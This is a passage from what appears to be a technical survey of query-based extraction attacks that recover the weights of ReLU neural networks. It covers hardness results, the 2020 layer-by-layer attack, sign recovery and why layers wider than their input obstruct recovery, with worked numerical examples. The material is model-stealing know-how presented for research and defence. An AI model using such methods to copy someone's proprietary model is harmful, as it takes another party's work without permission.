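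### One hidden layer without general position

Some networks are out of reach for the binary search. Chen, Klivans and Meka give the example of a "bump". The function

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1.01) − ReLU(2x − 2.01)

is zero everywhere except between 1 and 1.01, where it rises to 0.005 and falls again. An attacker who starts a binary search on the interval from −10 to 10 finds slope zero at both ends and in the middle, and has no reason to search either half. The only way to find the bump is to query points at most 0.01 apart, and a bump half as wide needs twice as many queries. So no fixed number of queries is enough to recover every network exactly. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, give a similar argument. For any finite set of inputs between 0 and 1, they construct two different ReLU networks with three hidden neurons each that agree on all of those inputs.

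The bump breaks one of Daniely and Granot's conditions because the pieces on either side of it have the same affine function, zero. Slightly perturbing the weights makes the two slopes differ by a tiny amount. An attacker with exact arithmetic can detect this difference and begin the search.

Chen, Klivans and Meka assume no such perturbation. They consider networks with k hidden neurons, weight vectors of length at most R and biases of at most B, with no other condition on the weights. Neurons can be parallel, nearly identical or far more numerous than the inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed chance of failure, their algorithm outputs a network f′ with

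E[(f(x) − f′(x))²] ≤ ε,

where the average is over inputs x whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The bump explains why the dependence on 1/ε can't improve to log(1/ε), as binary search would suggest.

The attacker draws a random line, cuts a long segment of it into short pieces of equal length, and estimates the gradient and constant term at the middle of each piece, without searching for creases. Each difference between two pieces' estimates becomes a candidate neuron. If a crease is well separated from its neighbours, the estimates on either side of it give the corresponding neuron's weights and bias.

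The difficult case is a cluster of creases closer together than the length of a piece. Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that on a random line this almost always means that the neurons are nearly the same up to sign and scale. The attacker can then replace the whole cluster, with little error, by one recovered hyperplane in both orientations or by a single affine function. Finally, the attacker queries random inputs and uses least squares to fit a weighted sum of all the candidates to the network's outputs.

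The attacker does not need to determine signs separately, because subtracting each pair of pieces in both orders produces every candidate in both orientations, as in the method of Milli and colleagues. The fit also includes the raw inputs and a constant, so it can supply the affine term that the proof needs for clusters whose neurons nearly cancel.

This guarantee is much weaker than exact recovery in two respects. It bounds an average over Gaussian inputs, and the inputs an attacker cares about, such as photographs, may have almost no probability under that distribution. The copy also has many more neurons than the target, so it does not reveal the architecture, as Daniely and Granot remark. To halve the permitted root-mean-square error, the algorithm needs about 23 times as many pieces and about 500 times as many candidate pairs.

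Later work has mostly extended these results to noisy answers. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) handles sums of k ReLUs even when no such sum fits the answers exactly. The running time is polynomial in d and, for a fixed accuracy, in k, but it grows exponentially as the accuracy improves. For a single ReLU with a bias, *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses close to the smallest possible number of queries. If the neuron is active on a fraction p of inputs, the attacker may need about 1/p queries to find one active input, and then roughly d more near it. According to *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), efficient algorithms for one hidden layer still generally guarantee only an approximate copy for a particular input distribution, and exact recovery typically needs further assumptions about the weights.

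The attacker's freedom to choose the inputs is essential. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) considers a learner who sees only random Gaussian inputs and the network's outputs with a little Gaussian noise added. It proves that, if a standard lattice problem is hard, no efficient learner can predict the outputs noticeably better than by always guessing their average. The result applies to networks whose width grows slightly faster than √(d·log d), which is far below d, so even contractive networks can be hard to learn without queries.

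### Networks that hide a secret key

With more hidden layers, queries are no longer enough. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves this by building networks around pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to map a string of bits to a single bit, and no efficient algorithm without the key can tell it from a random function by querying it.

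Suppose that ReLU networks with L hidden layers, and a size polynomial in the number of inputs, can compute a family of pseudorandom functions. Then no efficient attacker can extract every polynomial-size network with L + 2 hidden layers, even approximately. The attacker may query any real-valued input and read the exact output, and succeeds if the copy's mean squared error over Gaussian inputs is at most 1/16. (Always answering 1/2 to a random 0 or 1 gives an error of 1/4.)

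Two assumptions provide suitable functions:

- The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption concerns certain mathematical groups. It states that someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ cannot efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random element. It gives pseudorandom functions that four layers can compute, and so hard networks with six hidden layers.
- The learning-with-errors assumption states that no one can efficiently tell noisy linear equations in modular arithmetic from random numbers. It gives hard networks whose number of hidden layers is some constant.

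Either assumption is enough. If someone broke both, the theorem would lose this support, but that alone would not provide a way to extract the networks.

The construction has to prevent the attacker from learning anything by querying real numbers instead of bits. It first turns each input into a bit with a steep ramp, which is 0 for clearly negative inputs and 1 for clearly positive ones. The next layers compute the pseudorandom function of those bits. Another part of the network computes a penalty that is at least 1 whenever some input is close enough to zero to fall on the ramp. The penalty is subtracted inside the last ReLU, so the output is 0 for those inputs.

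For example, the input (0.8, −1.3, 0.4) becomes the bits 1, 0, 1, and the network returns the pseudorandom function's value for 101. Small changes to the input don't change the output. If the attacker raises the second coordinate past zero, the output is 0 near the crossing and then the value for 111. Each query reveals at most one value of the pseudorandom function. Anyone who could query that function on bits could therefore answer all the attacker's queries without knowing the key. An efficient extraction attack would then predict a pseudorandom function, which contradicts the assumption.

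The key-dependent neurons switch on or off only while some input is on a ramp, and there the last ReLU hides their creases. The creases that the attacker can see are in the same places for every key. The first layer is expansive, since a ramp takes two ReLUs per input, but its weights are the same for every key and the attacker could know them in advance. The later layers protect the key by hiding their creases, and width plays no part in this.

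These networks are specially built, and the theorem does not apply to networks that come from ordinary training. It shows only that no efficient method can work for all networks of this depth and size.

### How the positive and negative results fit together

Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm works for every network with one hidden layer, while the Diffie–Hellman result applies only to networks with six or more. For networks with two to five hidden layers, the worst case is open. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues expect the question to be hard to settle, because it is closely related to a long-standing problem about circuits. The shallowest known pseudorandom functions based on widely believed assumptions need threshold circuits of depth four, and no one knows whether depth three is enough. The title of their paper refers to a separate theorem about learning networks with two hidden layers from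 random examples, which does not apply to query attacks.

Daniely and Granot's result for two hidden layers also allows exceptions. There are finitely many keys of any given size, so the hard networks that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues construct form a set of measure zero. The outputs of these networks are also constant over large regions, which the condition on partial derivatives is meant to exclude. A theorem about almost all deep networks could therefore be true without contradicting the hardness result. Daniely and Granot believe similar results are possible for deeper networks but do not prove any.

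In the hard networks, a moderate number of answers already contains enough information, so the obstacle is computation. Sarangi and colleagues consider ReLU networks with L layers and q parameters, with both parameters and inputs bounded. For any fixed accuracy and failure probability, on the order of L·q·log q random queries are enough to ensure that, with high probability, every network of the same architecture that gives the same answers is close to the target on average. This holds for layers of any width, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find such a network.

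*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives an efficient query algorithm for some deep networks, namely those that use polynomials in place of ReLUs and whose output is a convex function of the input. Its running time is polynomial when the degree and number of layers are fixed, although the exponent grows with the square of the number of layers. The convexity condition excludes functions like the ones above, whose output jumps between 0 and 1 with no visible pattern.

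## The 2020 layer-by-layer attack on deep networks

In a deep network, the attacker can choose exactly what the first hidden layer receives, but controls the inputs to later layers only indirectly, through the layers before them. The attacker also finds critical points from every layer mixed together. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 how to extract such networks with few queries. By their account, a layer wider than its input makes only the recovery of signs harder. Unless the layers shrink quickly, their attack tries every combination of signs in a layer, which takes few queries, but the amount of computation doubles with each extra neuron.

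### Following a crease as it bends

The attack builds on the method of Rolnick and Körding, who proved that a neuron's crease bends exactly where it crosses the crease of a neuron in an earlier layer. They used the bends to sort neurons into layers and to measure weights. Before their work, nobody had recovered even the first layer of a network with two or more hidden layers.

For the first layer, the attacker searches for critical points along long line segments far from the origin, where creases are less crowded. The attacker runs many short searches around each critical point to find nearby points on the same crease, then fits a hyperplane to them by regression. Next, the attacker checks whether the output still bends at distant points on that hyperplane. If it bends at all of them, the crease is a complete hyperplane and its neuron belongs to the first layer. Otherwise, the attacker saves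 the critical point for later.

For deeper layers, the attacker follows each crease and measures how much it bends. Suppose the first layer outputs u = ReLU(x₁) and v = ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer neuron receives 2u + 3v − 6. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the neuron's crease is the line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 6, and the attacker measures its perpendicular direction, up to scale, as (1, 1.5). The attacker follows this line to (3, 0), where it meets the first-layer crease x₂ = 0. Past that point, the neuron's crease runs along x₁ = 3, with perpendicular direction (1, 0).

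Only v switched at the crossing, so the two directions, once correctly scaled, can differ only by a multiple of v's weight vector, (0, 1). Subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 1.5) gives (0, 1.5), so the second-layer neuron's weight from v is 1.5 times its weight from u. This matches the true weights, which are 3 from v and 2 from u.

The attacker can also tell from these measurements which side of x₂ = 0 activates v. If v were active where x₂ is negative, then u alone would determine the crease's direction where x₂ is positive, and the attacker would have measured (1, 0) there instead of (1, 1.5). Rolnick and Körding combine many such conditions into an overdetermined system and solve it for the signs of the previous layer.

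The theorem covers networks of any depth and width, provided that each neuron's crease is a single connected surface and the creases of any two neurons joined by a weight cross somewhere. If the creases never cross, the weight can be impossible to recover. For example, if a first-layer neuron is inactive wherever the second-layer neuron it feeds is active, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't affect any output.

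In experiments, the attack recovered the first layer of networks with several hidden layers. It recovered the second layer only in networks with two hidden layers, the first of which had 10 neurons. A small fraction of the second-layer weights sometimes stayed unknown because the attacker found no crossing, but the other weights were accurate.

Rolnick and Körding rejected the simpler approach of running the first-layer method again on the second layer, because it requires the attacker to produce any chosen set of first-layer outputs, and ReLU networks are hard to invert. Carlini and colleagues found that the attacker often doesn't need this control and can instead use whatever changes in the first layer's outputs they can cause.

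### Telling the layers apart

Carlini and colleagues' attack starts by searching random lines for critical points, and it needs at least two for every neuron in the network. If each search were equally likely to hit any of the N neurons, this would take many more than N·ln N points. Their largest deep target, the 80-40-20-1 network, has 60 hidden neurons, so N·ln N is about 250.

No other neuron switches close to a critical point of a first-layer neuron, so the deeper layers act as a fixed affine function there. The gradient subtraction used in the one-hidden-layer attack therefore still gives the neuron's signature. The attacker doesn't yet know which critical points belong to the first layer, so they run the subtraction at every critical point and keep the vectors that repeat. A deeper neuron's vector changes from one part of its crease to another. For example, the second-layer neuron in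 the example above gives (1, 1.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The attacker applies the same rule to each later layer. Once they have extracted some layers, they can also calculate where a search line crosses the creases of those layers and query only the stretches between the crossings. This avoids using queries on neurons they have already recovered.

Carlini and colleagues considered it exceedingly unlikely that results from deeper neurons would agree by chance. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, showed that they can agree for a systematic reason. If two critical points lie on the same flat piece of a deeper neuron's crease, the crease has the same perpendicular direction at both, so the neuron looks like one from the first layer. When the attacker is working on a later layer, a deeper neuron similarly looks like one from that layer if all neurons between the target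 layer and the deeper neuron are in the same state at both points. Liu and colleagues ran the 2020 method on the fourth layer of a network with eight hidden layers and found several of these false neurons among the candidates.

The problem is small in shallow networks, because fewer of the critical points come from deeper layers. In deeper networks, Liu and colleagues reduce it with a test. They use the extracted layers to predict about 100 places where a candidate's crease should meet creases they already know, then query the target to check that the crease is there. If it is missing from any of these places, it has bent at a neuron they haven't extracted, so the candidate belongs to a deeper layer. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the candidate belongs to the layer being extracted, because a deeper crease may not bend anywhere they checked.

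### Solving for a deeper neuron's weights

In the first layer, the attacker can change one input at a time and read off one weight after another. In a deeper layer, a small step in the network's input usually changes many of the previous layer's outputs at once. The attacker can calculate these changes without any queries, because they know all the earlier layers. When the attacker crosses a neuron's crease along some direction, the slope of the output jumps by

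c · |w · Δy|,

where w is the neuron's weight vector, Δy is the change in the previous layer's outputs per unit step, and c is an unknown factor that depends on the layers after it. Each random direction gives one linear equation for the weights. The attacker takes slightly more directions than there are unknowns and solves by least squares. Extra measurements along sums of directions settle the relative signs that the absolute value hides, as in the one-layer attack.

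Take a neuron with weights (2, −1, 3, 4, −2) from five neurons in the previous layer, and a critical point, A, at which only neurons 1, 2 and 4 of those five are active. Suppose that c is 0.5 and that the attacker measures these jumps along three directions:

| Change in outputs 1, 2 and 4 | Jump in slope |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 3 |

The only solution is (1, −0.5, 2), which is half of the true weights 2, −1 and 4. (The attacker must be able to cause as many independent changes as there are active neurons, and in deeper networks this often fails.)

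The measurements at A contain no information about neurons 3 and 5. Both output zero there, and they continue to output zero after any small step. The result is a partial signature, meaning a signature that lacks the weights from the inactive neurons. It would be convenient to find a critical point where the whole previous layer is active, but Carlini and colleagues note that this isn't possible in general. They instead combine partial signatures from several critical points of the same neuron. In this example, two further points B and C have different active neurons:

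| Critical point | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | – | 2 | – |
| B | – | 1 | −3 | −4 | – |
| C | 1 | – | 1.5 | – | −1 |

Each row has its own unknown scale. A and B share the entries for neurons 2 and 4. In both rows the entry for neuron 4 is −4 times the entry for neuron 2, so the attacker concludes that A and B come from the same neuron. Multiplying B by −0.5 makes the shared entries equal, and merging the two rows gives (1, −0.5, 1.5, 2, –). This agrees with C on neurons 1 and 3, and C supplies the missing fifth entry. The result is (1, −0.5, 1.5, 2, −1), which is half of the true weight vector.

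A and C share only neuron 1. Any two rows can be rescaled to agree on one entry, so this overlap alone would not show that the points belong to the same neuron. A critical point D of some other neuron might give (1, 2, –, 2, –). Its entries for neurons 2 and 4 are equal, unlike A's, so the attacker does not merge the two. An overlap of two or more entries both sets the scale and checks the match, provided that no two neurons in the layer have several weights in the same proportions.

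Rounding errors complicate the matching. If the attacker scales every row so that its first entry is 1, and the true first weight is tiny, the large relative error in that weight spreads to all the other entries. Carlini and colleagues therefore group rows without relying on any one entry. They link two rows when more than log d₀ of their entries agree to within 10⁻⁵, where d₀ is the number of network inputs, and they treat each linked group as one neuron. Within a group, they estimate the scale factor between two rows as the median of the ratios of their entries. If those ratios vary widely, they compute the factor through a third row that matches both of the others better.

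Signatures built from random critical points often lack a few weights even after many merges. To recover a missing weight, the attacker starts from a critical point of the neuron and follows its crease into a region where the previous-layer neuron connected by that weight is active. Once the signature is complete, the attacker calculates the bias as in the one-layer attack.

### Signs when the layers shrink quickly

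To find a neuron's sign in the one-layer attack, the attacker raises and then lowers what that neuron receives while keeping everything else in the layer fixed. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this test Freeze. In a deeper layer, the attacker has to find a network input that gives the target layer the chosen values. The attacker works backwards, choosing outputs of the previous layer that would produce those values, then outputs of the layer before that, and so on back to the network's input.

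This requires that no layer be wider than the one before it, since otherwise some combinations of values are out of reach. But even a network that meets this condition can defeat the test, because ReLUs never output negative numbers. Suppose that the previous layer outputs y₁ and y₂, and that the two neurons of the target layer receive

p = y₁ − y₂ and q = y₁ + y₂ + 1.

The weight matrix is invertible, so each pair (p, q) corresponds to exactly one pair (y₁, y₂). For p = q = 0 the pair is (−0.5, −0.5), which the previous layer can't output. At a critical point of the first neuron where p = 0 and q = 1.4, raising p by 1 without changing q would require y₁ = 0.7 and y₂ = −0.3, which is also impossible.

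A smaller step would solve the second problem, since raising p by 0.2 takes a step of only (0.3, 0.1). But small steps don't help with inactive neurons. If the neuron behind y₂ receives −5, y₂ stays at zero under any small change to the network's input, and the attacker cannot change p and q independently. About half of a layer's neurons are inactive at a typical input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore say that each layer must have roughly half as many neurons as the one before it, to make up for the lost directions. The 80-40-20-1 network shrinks at this rate.

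The attacker can find out in advance whether the test will work, because searching for a suitable input uses only the layers already extracted and requires no queries. If the search fails, Carlini and colleagues use a more demanding procedure. Expansive networks always require it, but so do many others, such as the image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked, which has eight hidden layers of equal width.

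### Signs by exhaustive search

A layer of d neurons has 2^d possible sign patterns, and the fallback tries them all. In the last hidden layer it is easy to test a pattern. The attacker calculates the layer's outputs under that pattern for more than d inputs, and solves for the output weights by least squares. Only the correct pattern should fit the target's answers exactly. (In fact the attacker could skip this search, because wrong signs in the last hidden layer add only the affine term that Daniely and Granot recover separately.)

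In earlier layers, more ReLUs follow, so the attacker can't test a sign pattern by fitting the output. Extracting the next layer for every pattern would take exponentially many queries. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by collecting critical points of one neuron in the next layer and reusing them to test every pattern. The neuron's input is zero at each of these points, so if the signs are right, the current layer's outputs y satisfy w·y + b = 0 with the same w and b at every point. If the signs are wrong, there is almost never a non-zero w that works.

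The second-layer neuron that receives 2u + 3v − 6 is an example. Suppose the attacker has four of its critical points and has located the creases x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, but doesn't know which side of each crease is active. The table gives the outputs (u, v) that each guess about the active sides implies at those points.

| Guess | At (−1, 2) | At (1.5, 1) | At (0.75, 1.5) | At (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
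| both signs right | (0, 2) | (1.5, 1) | (0.75, 1.5) | (3, 0) |
| u reversed | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| v reversed | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0.75, 0) | (3, 2) |
| both reversed | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

The pairs lie on a single line, 2u + 3v = 6, only when both signs are right. But if all the critical points came from the region where x₁ and x₂ are positive, reversing both signs would give (0, 0) every time, and the wrong guess would pass. The attacker therefore needs critical points on both sides of the crease of every neuron in the layer.

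To collect them, the attacker traces the next-layer neuron's crease from region to region, as Rolnick and Körding did. Missing signs don't prevent this, because reversing a neuron doesn't move its crease. The steps are:

1. Take a critical point that lies on none of the known creases, and estimate the direction perpendicular to its own crease.
2. Choose a direction that runs along the crease, and use the extracted layers to calculate how far away the nearest known crease is. This takes no queries.
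3. Check that the neuron's crease runs straight up to that distance and bends beyond it. If it doesn't, the neuron is probably in a deeper layer, and the attacker starts again from another point.
4. Step just past the known crease, search parallel to it until the neuron's crease turns up again, and continue from there.

Small errors in the estimated direction would make the attacker drift off the crease over a long step. Carlini and colleagues therefore stop partway, find the crease again with a short search, and correct the direction before going on. At a crossing, they draw a small square around the point where the two creases meet. Each crease crosses the square's edges twice, giving four critical points. They keep doubling the square until a fifth appears, which means the square has reached another neuron's crease. They then continue from the point where the crease they are following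 crossed the largest square.

A crease has d₀ − 1 dimensions, and a random walk along it would eventually collect points on both sides of every neuron in the layer. Carlini and colleagues instead pick a neuron that they have seen on only one side, compare 1,000 random directions, and take the one that brings that neuron closest to switching. This cuts the number of queries by several orders of magnitude.

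The number of queries grows linearly with the width of the layer, but the computation doubles with each added neuron. Foerster and colleagues timed the 2020 attack on a laptop processor, targeting the second hidden layer of networks trained on random data. Sign recovery took 194 seconds for 20 neurons, and they estimate it would take about 36 hours for 25 and two months for 30. Signature recovery took less than a minute in all three cases.

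The attacker also needs every sign to be correct. Foerster and colleagues found that one wrong sign in a layer makes signature recovery fail in the next, because the attacker then calculates the wrong inputs to that layer.

### What the attack extracted

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on four networks with more than one hidden layer. They also ran Rolnick and Körding's method on two of them.

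| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Worst-case output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^22 | 2^−3.4 | 2^−12 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^16.0 | 2^−38.0 | 2^−36 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Rolnick and Körding | 2^25 | failed | failed |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^17.1 | 2^−38.7 | 2^−37 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^17.8 | 2^−23.4 | 2^−27.1 |
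| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^18.5 | 2^−40.4 | 2^−39.7 |

Extracting the 80-40-20-1 network took about 370,000 queries, or 92 per weight, and the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 10⁻¹² in the worst case. Errors this small require refining each layer's weights before extracting the next, because errors grow from layer to layer.

The 10-20-20-1 network is the only one with an expansive layer. Rolnick and Körding's method failed to recover it in ten attempts, while the 2020 attack recovered it with about 140,000 queries. (Carlini and colleagues list 420 parameters for this network, but 10 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 is 620. Their other counts are right.) An expansion factor of 2 therefore did not stop the attack, but 20 neurons is about the widest layer for which trying every sign pattern is quick.

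For some networks, Carlini and colleagues could not match the copy's weights to the original's by reordering and rescaling neurons, even though the two networks' outputs agreed to within 2^−45 on all but a billionth of inputs. They suspected that ReLU networks have symmetries beyond these two, as Rolnick and Körding had also found.

Random training data made these targets easier to attack than networks trained on real images. When Foerster and colleagues recovered the signatures of the second hidden layer in 784-64-64-1 networks, a network trained on random data took just over two minutes on average, while two trained on the MNIST digits took 8 minutes and 77 minutes. They attribute the longer times to neurons that are rarely active in trained networks, which make it hard to find critical points that reveal the weights from those neurons.

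Depth was a bigger obstacle. Foerster and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After more than 36 hours, their improved version of the signature method had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. Wide layers can't be the reason, since every layer after the first had as many neurons as inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had already replaced the exhaustive search for signs with a polynomial-time method, but they assumed the signatures were already known. According to *Normal Alignment* (2026), Liu and colleagues' repairs to signature recovery extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight.

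## Why a layer wider than its input obstructs recovery

The argument that wide layers protect a network is based on counting. Around any one input, an attacker can make only a limited number of independent small movements, and later layers cannot add to that number. If a layer has more neurons than that, one location has more unknowns than the attacker can measure there. This makes it harder to find the signs of the wide layer's own neurons and the weights of the neurons in the next layer.

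### The space of control

Within a linear region, a small change Δ to the network's input changes the first hidden layer's output by I₁A₁Δ and the second's by I₂A₂I₁A₁Δ, where the A's are the weight matrices and the I's mark the active neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues define a layer's space of control, around a given input, as the set of changes to that layer's input that some Δ can produce. The dimension of this space, called the number of degrees of freedom, equals the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of the matrix that multiplies Δ.

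The rank of a product of matrices is at most the rank of any of its factors, so later layers cannot restore a lost degree of freedom. The number of degrees of freedom is therefore at most the number of network inputs, and at most the smallest number of active neurons in any earlier layer.

Suppose the first layer outputs u = ReLU(x₁) and v = ReLU(x₂), and the two neurons of the second layer receive u + v and u − v. At the input (2, −1), u is 2 and v is 0, and v stays at 0 under any small change to the input. Both second-layer neurons are active, but near this input they both receive u, so the signal they send to the third layer has only one degree of freedom.

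About half of a layer's neurons are inactive at a typical input, but this does not halve the number of degrees of freedom at each layer, because the weights mix the signals. In the example, the one remaining movement reaches both second-layer neurons, so if either were inactive, it would still pass through the other. If the signals were not mixed and the second-layer neurons received u − 3 and v + 1, the first would be inactive and the second would never change, so the attacker would have no control.

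Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured the average number of degrees of freedom over 10,000 random inputs to their CIFAR-10 image classifier.

| Hidden layer | Neurons | Degrees of freedom at its input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 3072 |
| 2 | 256 | 127 |
| 3 | 256 | 80 |
| 4 | 256 | 71 |
| 5 to 8 | 256 | 68 |

From the fifth layer on, the attacker has 68 degrees of freedom to control 256 neurons, although no layer is wider than its input. A shortage of control can therefore occur without a wide layer, but a wide layer causes one at every input. In the CIFAR-10 network, the attacker can search for an input at which all 256 first-layer neurons are active, which gives 256 degrees of freedom in the second layer. If a network has 100 input dimensions and a first layer of 200 neurons, the attacker has at most 100 degrees of freedom at any input.

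### Signs in the wide layer

Adding a third neuron to the two-neuron network from the one-layer attack is enough to break the sign test:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 5).

To test the first neuron, the attacker needs a movement (v₁, v₂) that leaves the other two neurons' inputs unchanged. This requires 3v₁ − v₂ = 0 and v₁ − v₂ = 0, and the only solution is no movement. The same is true for the other two neurons. The direction (1, 3), which worked for the two-neuron network, now changes the third neuron's input by −2 per unit. One step from the critical point (2, 0) in this direction raises the output by 12, and one step in the opposite direction raises it by 2. The output changes on both sides, so the attacker can't tell on which side the first neuron is inactive.

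Canales-Martínez and colleagues have another test, which finds all the signs in a layer at once and does not hold any neuron still. The attacker picks an input away from any crease and makes small movements around it. For each movement, the attacker uses the signatures to calculate the change eⱼ in what each neuron j receives, up to that neuron's unknown multiplier, and measures the change in the output. This gives one linear equation,

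c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₙeₙ = change in output,

where cⱼ is the effect of neuron j on the output. An inactive neuron has no effect, so its cⱼ is zero. The unknown multipliers rescale the cⱼ or flip their signs but can't make a zero non-zero. Once the attacker has solved for the coefficients, the zeros show which neurons are inactive at that input, and therefore which signatures have the wrong sign. In the first two layers of the CIFAR-10 network, this took 257 queries and about 16 seconds per layer.

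In the three-neuron network, the gradient at the input (3, 0) is (0, 4). The attacker has to solve c₁(1, 2) + c₂(3, −1) + c₃(1, −1) = (0, 4), which is two equations for three unknowns. Among the solutions are these four:

| Explanation | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three active (correct) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| First neuron inactive | 0 | 2 | −6 |
| Second neuron inactive | 4/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| Third neuron inactive | 12/7 | −4/7 | 0 |

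More queries near (3, 0) would not help, because every small movement in the plane is a combination of two others.

With only one hidden layer, Daniely and Granot's affine correction would make these signs unnecessary. The shortage of independent equations becomes an obstacle when more ReLU layers follow the wide one. A 100-200-200 network followed by further layers has 200 unknown coefficients in its second hidden layer, but any one input gives at most 100 independent equations. The fallback in the 2020 attack would have to try up to 2^200 sign patterns, or about 10^60.

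The attacker can settle for a movement that changes the target neuron more than the others. But with d degrees of freedom in a layer of n neurons, the effect on the target is multiplied by about √(d/n), while the disturbance from the other neurons stays about the same.

### Weights in the layer after it

A wide first layer makes recovery harder in the next layer, where each neuron has one weight for every neuron in the wide layer. The wide layer's own signatures are no harder to recover than a narrow layer's.

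For the neuron with weights (2, −1, 3, 4, −2) from the previous section, three independent movements gave the partial signature (1, −0.5, 2) at critical point A, where only neurons 1, 2 and 4 of the previous layer were active. Suppose instead that an earlier layer has only two active neurons at A, so the attacker can only cause combinations of the changes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The attacker then learns only that the first two entries of the signature add up to 0.5 and the last two to 1.5. The true signature fits, but so does (1, −0.5, 2) + t·(1, −1, 1) for every number t. A least-squares routine that returns the shortest solution would give (−1/6, 2/3, 5/6), in which the first two signs are wrong.

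The attacker cannot detect the error from this calculation. Liu and colleagues identified such systems as a cause of wrong signatures in the 2020 method. In a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons, they found that only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer gave a system with a unique solution. The problem gets worse with depth because each additional layer may also have few active neurons. Abad and colleagues consider insufficient rank a more severe problem than missing entries because it can prevent the attacker from recovering a neuron at all.

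A wide layer can cause the same problem as early as the second layer. The following illustrative counts assume that half of the first layer's neurons are active at any input, independently of one another, and that the equations are in general position, meaning they have no accidental dependencies.

In a network with 100 inputs and a first layer of 400 neurons, each second-layer neuron has 400 weights. At any one critical point, only the weights from active first-layer neurons are visible, which is about 200 of them. The attacker can move the input in 100 independent directions and so gets 100 equations. Eliminating the unknown factor that multiplies every measurement uses one equation, which leaves 99 for the 199 ratios between the visible weights, so the solutions form a 100-dimensional family. A critical point with at most 100 active first-layer neurons would have a unique solution, but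 typically between 180 and 220 are active, so a random search would practically never find one.

Critical points in other linear regions give different equations for the same weights. Each supplies another 99, plus one more because the neuron's weights and bias must give zero at both the new point and the first. To determine the complete signature, the attacker needs 399 independent equations, one fewer than the number of weights. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) gives the same condition for combining measurements from several places. Four points supply exactly 399 equations, and a fifth supplies extra equations for checking. About five points are therefore enough, provided that every first-layer neuron is active at one or more of them. If the points were random, about 12 of the 400 neurons would be inactive at all five, and the attacker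 would need a few more points to find the weights on their outputs.

The attacker needs only five points per neuron, but must know that all five belong to the same neuron. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker cannot tell directly from a network's inputs and outputs which neuron a critical point belongs to. They identify the neuron using electromagnetic measurements of the device that runs the network.

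With queries alone, the attacker has to test whether the equations from different points have a common solution. In the example, any two points pass this test, even if they belong to different neurons. About 300 first-layer neurons are active at one or both points, so the attacker has at most 199 equations for about 300 visible weights, and a common solution always exists. Every group of three points passes too, because it gives at most 299 equations for about 350 visible weights. Four points give 399 equations for about 375 visible weights, so a point from another neuron would normally leave the system without a solution. If the second layer has 400 neurons, four random critical points of that layer belong to the same neuron about once in 64 million (400³) tries.

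At an expansion factor of 2, however, with half of the first layer's neurons active, there are about as many visible weights as inputs, so one critical point is often enough to determine those weights. The 10-20-20-1 network that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020 has this expansion factor. On the same assumptions, no more than 10 of its 20 first-layer neurons are active at about 59% of inputs, and at those points the equations have a unique solution. Its extraction is therefore weak evidence about layers four times as wide as their input.

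### What researchers conclude about width

Carlini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to expansive networks, except that recovering the signs requires the exponential search. Given the counts above, this seems too optimistic when the expansion factor is well above 2, because the equations for the next layer's weights then have many solutions.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe expansive networks and the exponential search for signs as the two main obstacles that the 2020 attack left open. Their experiments on an expansive network, with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons, cover only sign recovery.

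Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) reach a stronger conclusion in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which studies how to recover weights from a device's power consumption. They say the polynomial-time query attacks are limited to relatively small or simple contracting networks and don't apply to their own larger models, which are non-contracting or expanding. But they also cite precision, because their models use 16-bit arithmetic and the attacks usually need 64-bit. They did not run the attacks on their models to test which reason matters. Their description of the attacks also leaves out the experiments on the network with layers of 200 neurons, twice the number of inputs.

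### One location and many

The counting argument shows that measurements around one input can't determine a wide layer's signs or the next layer's weights. Measurements around many inputs might still determine them. The weights are the same everywhere, but the set of active neurons changes from one linear region to the next, so measuring in new regions gives new equations.

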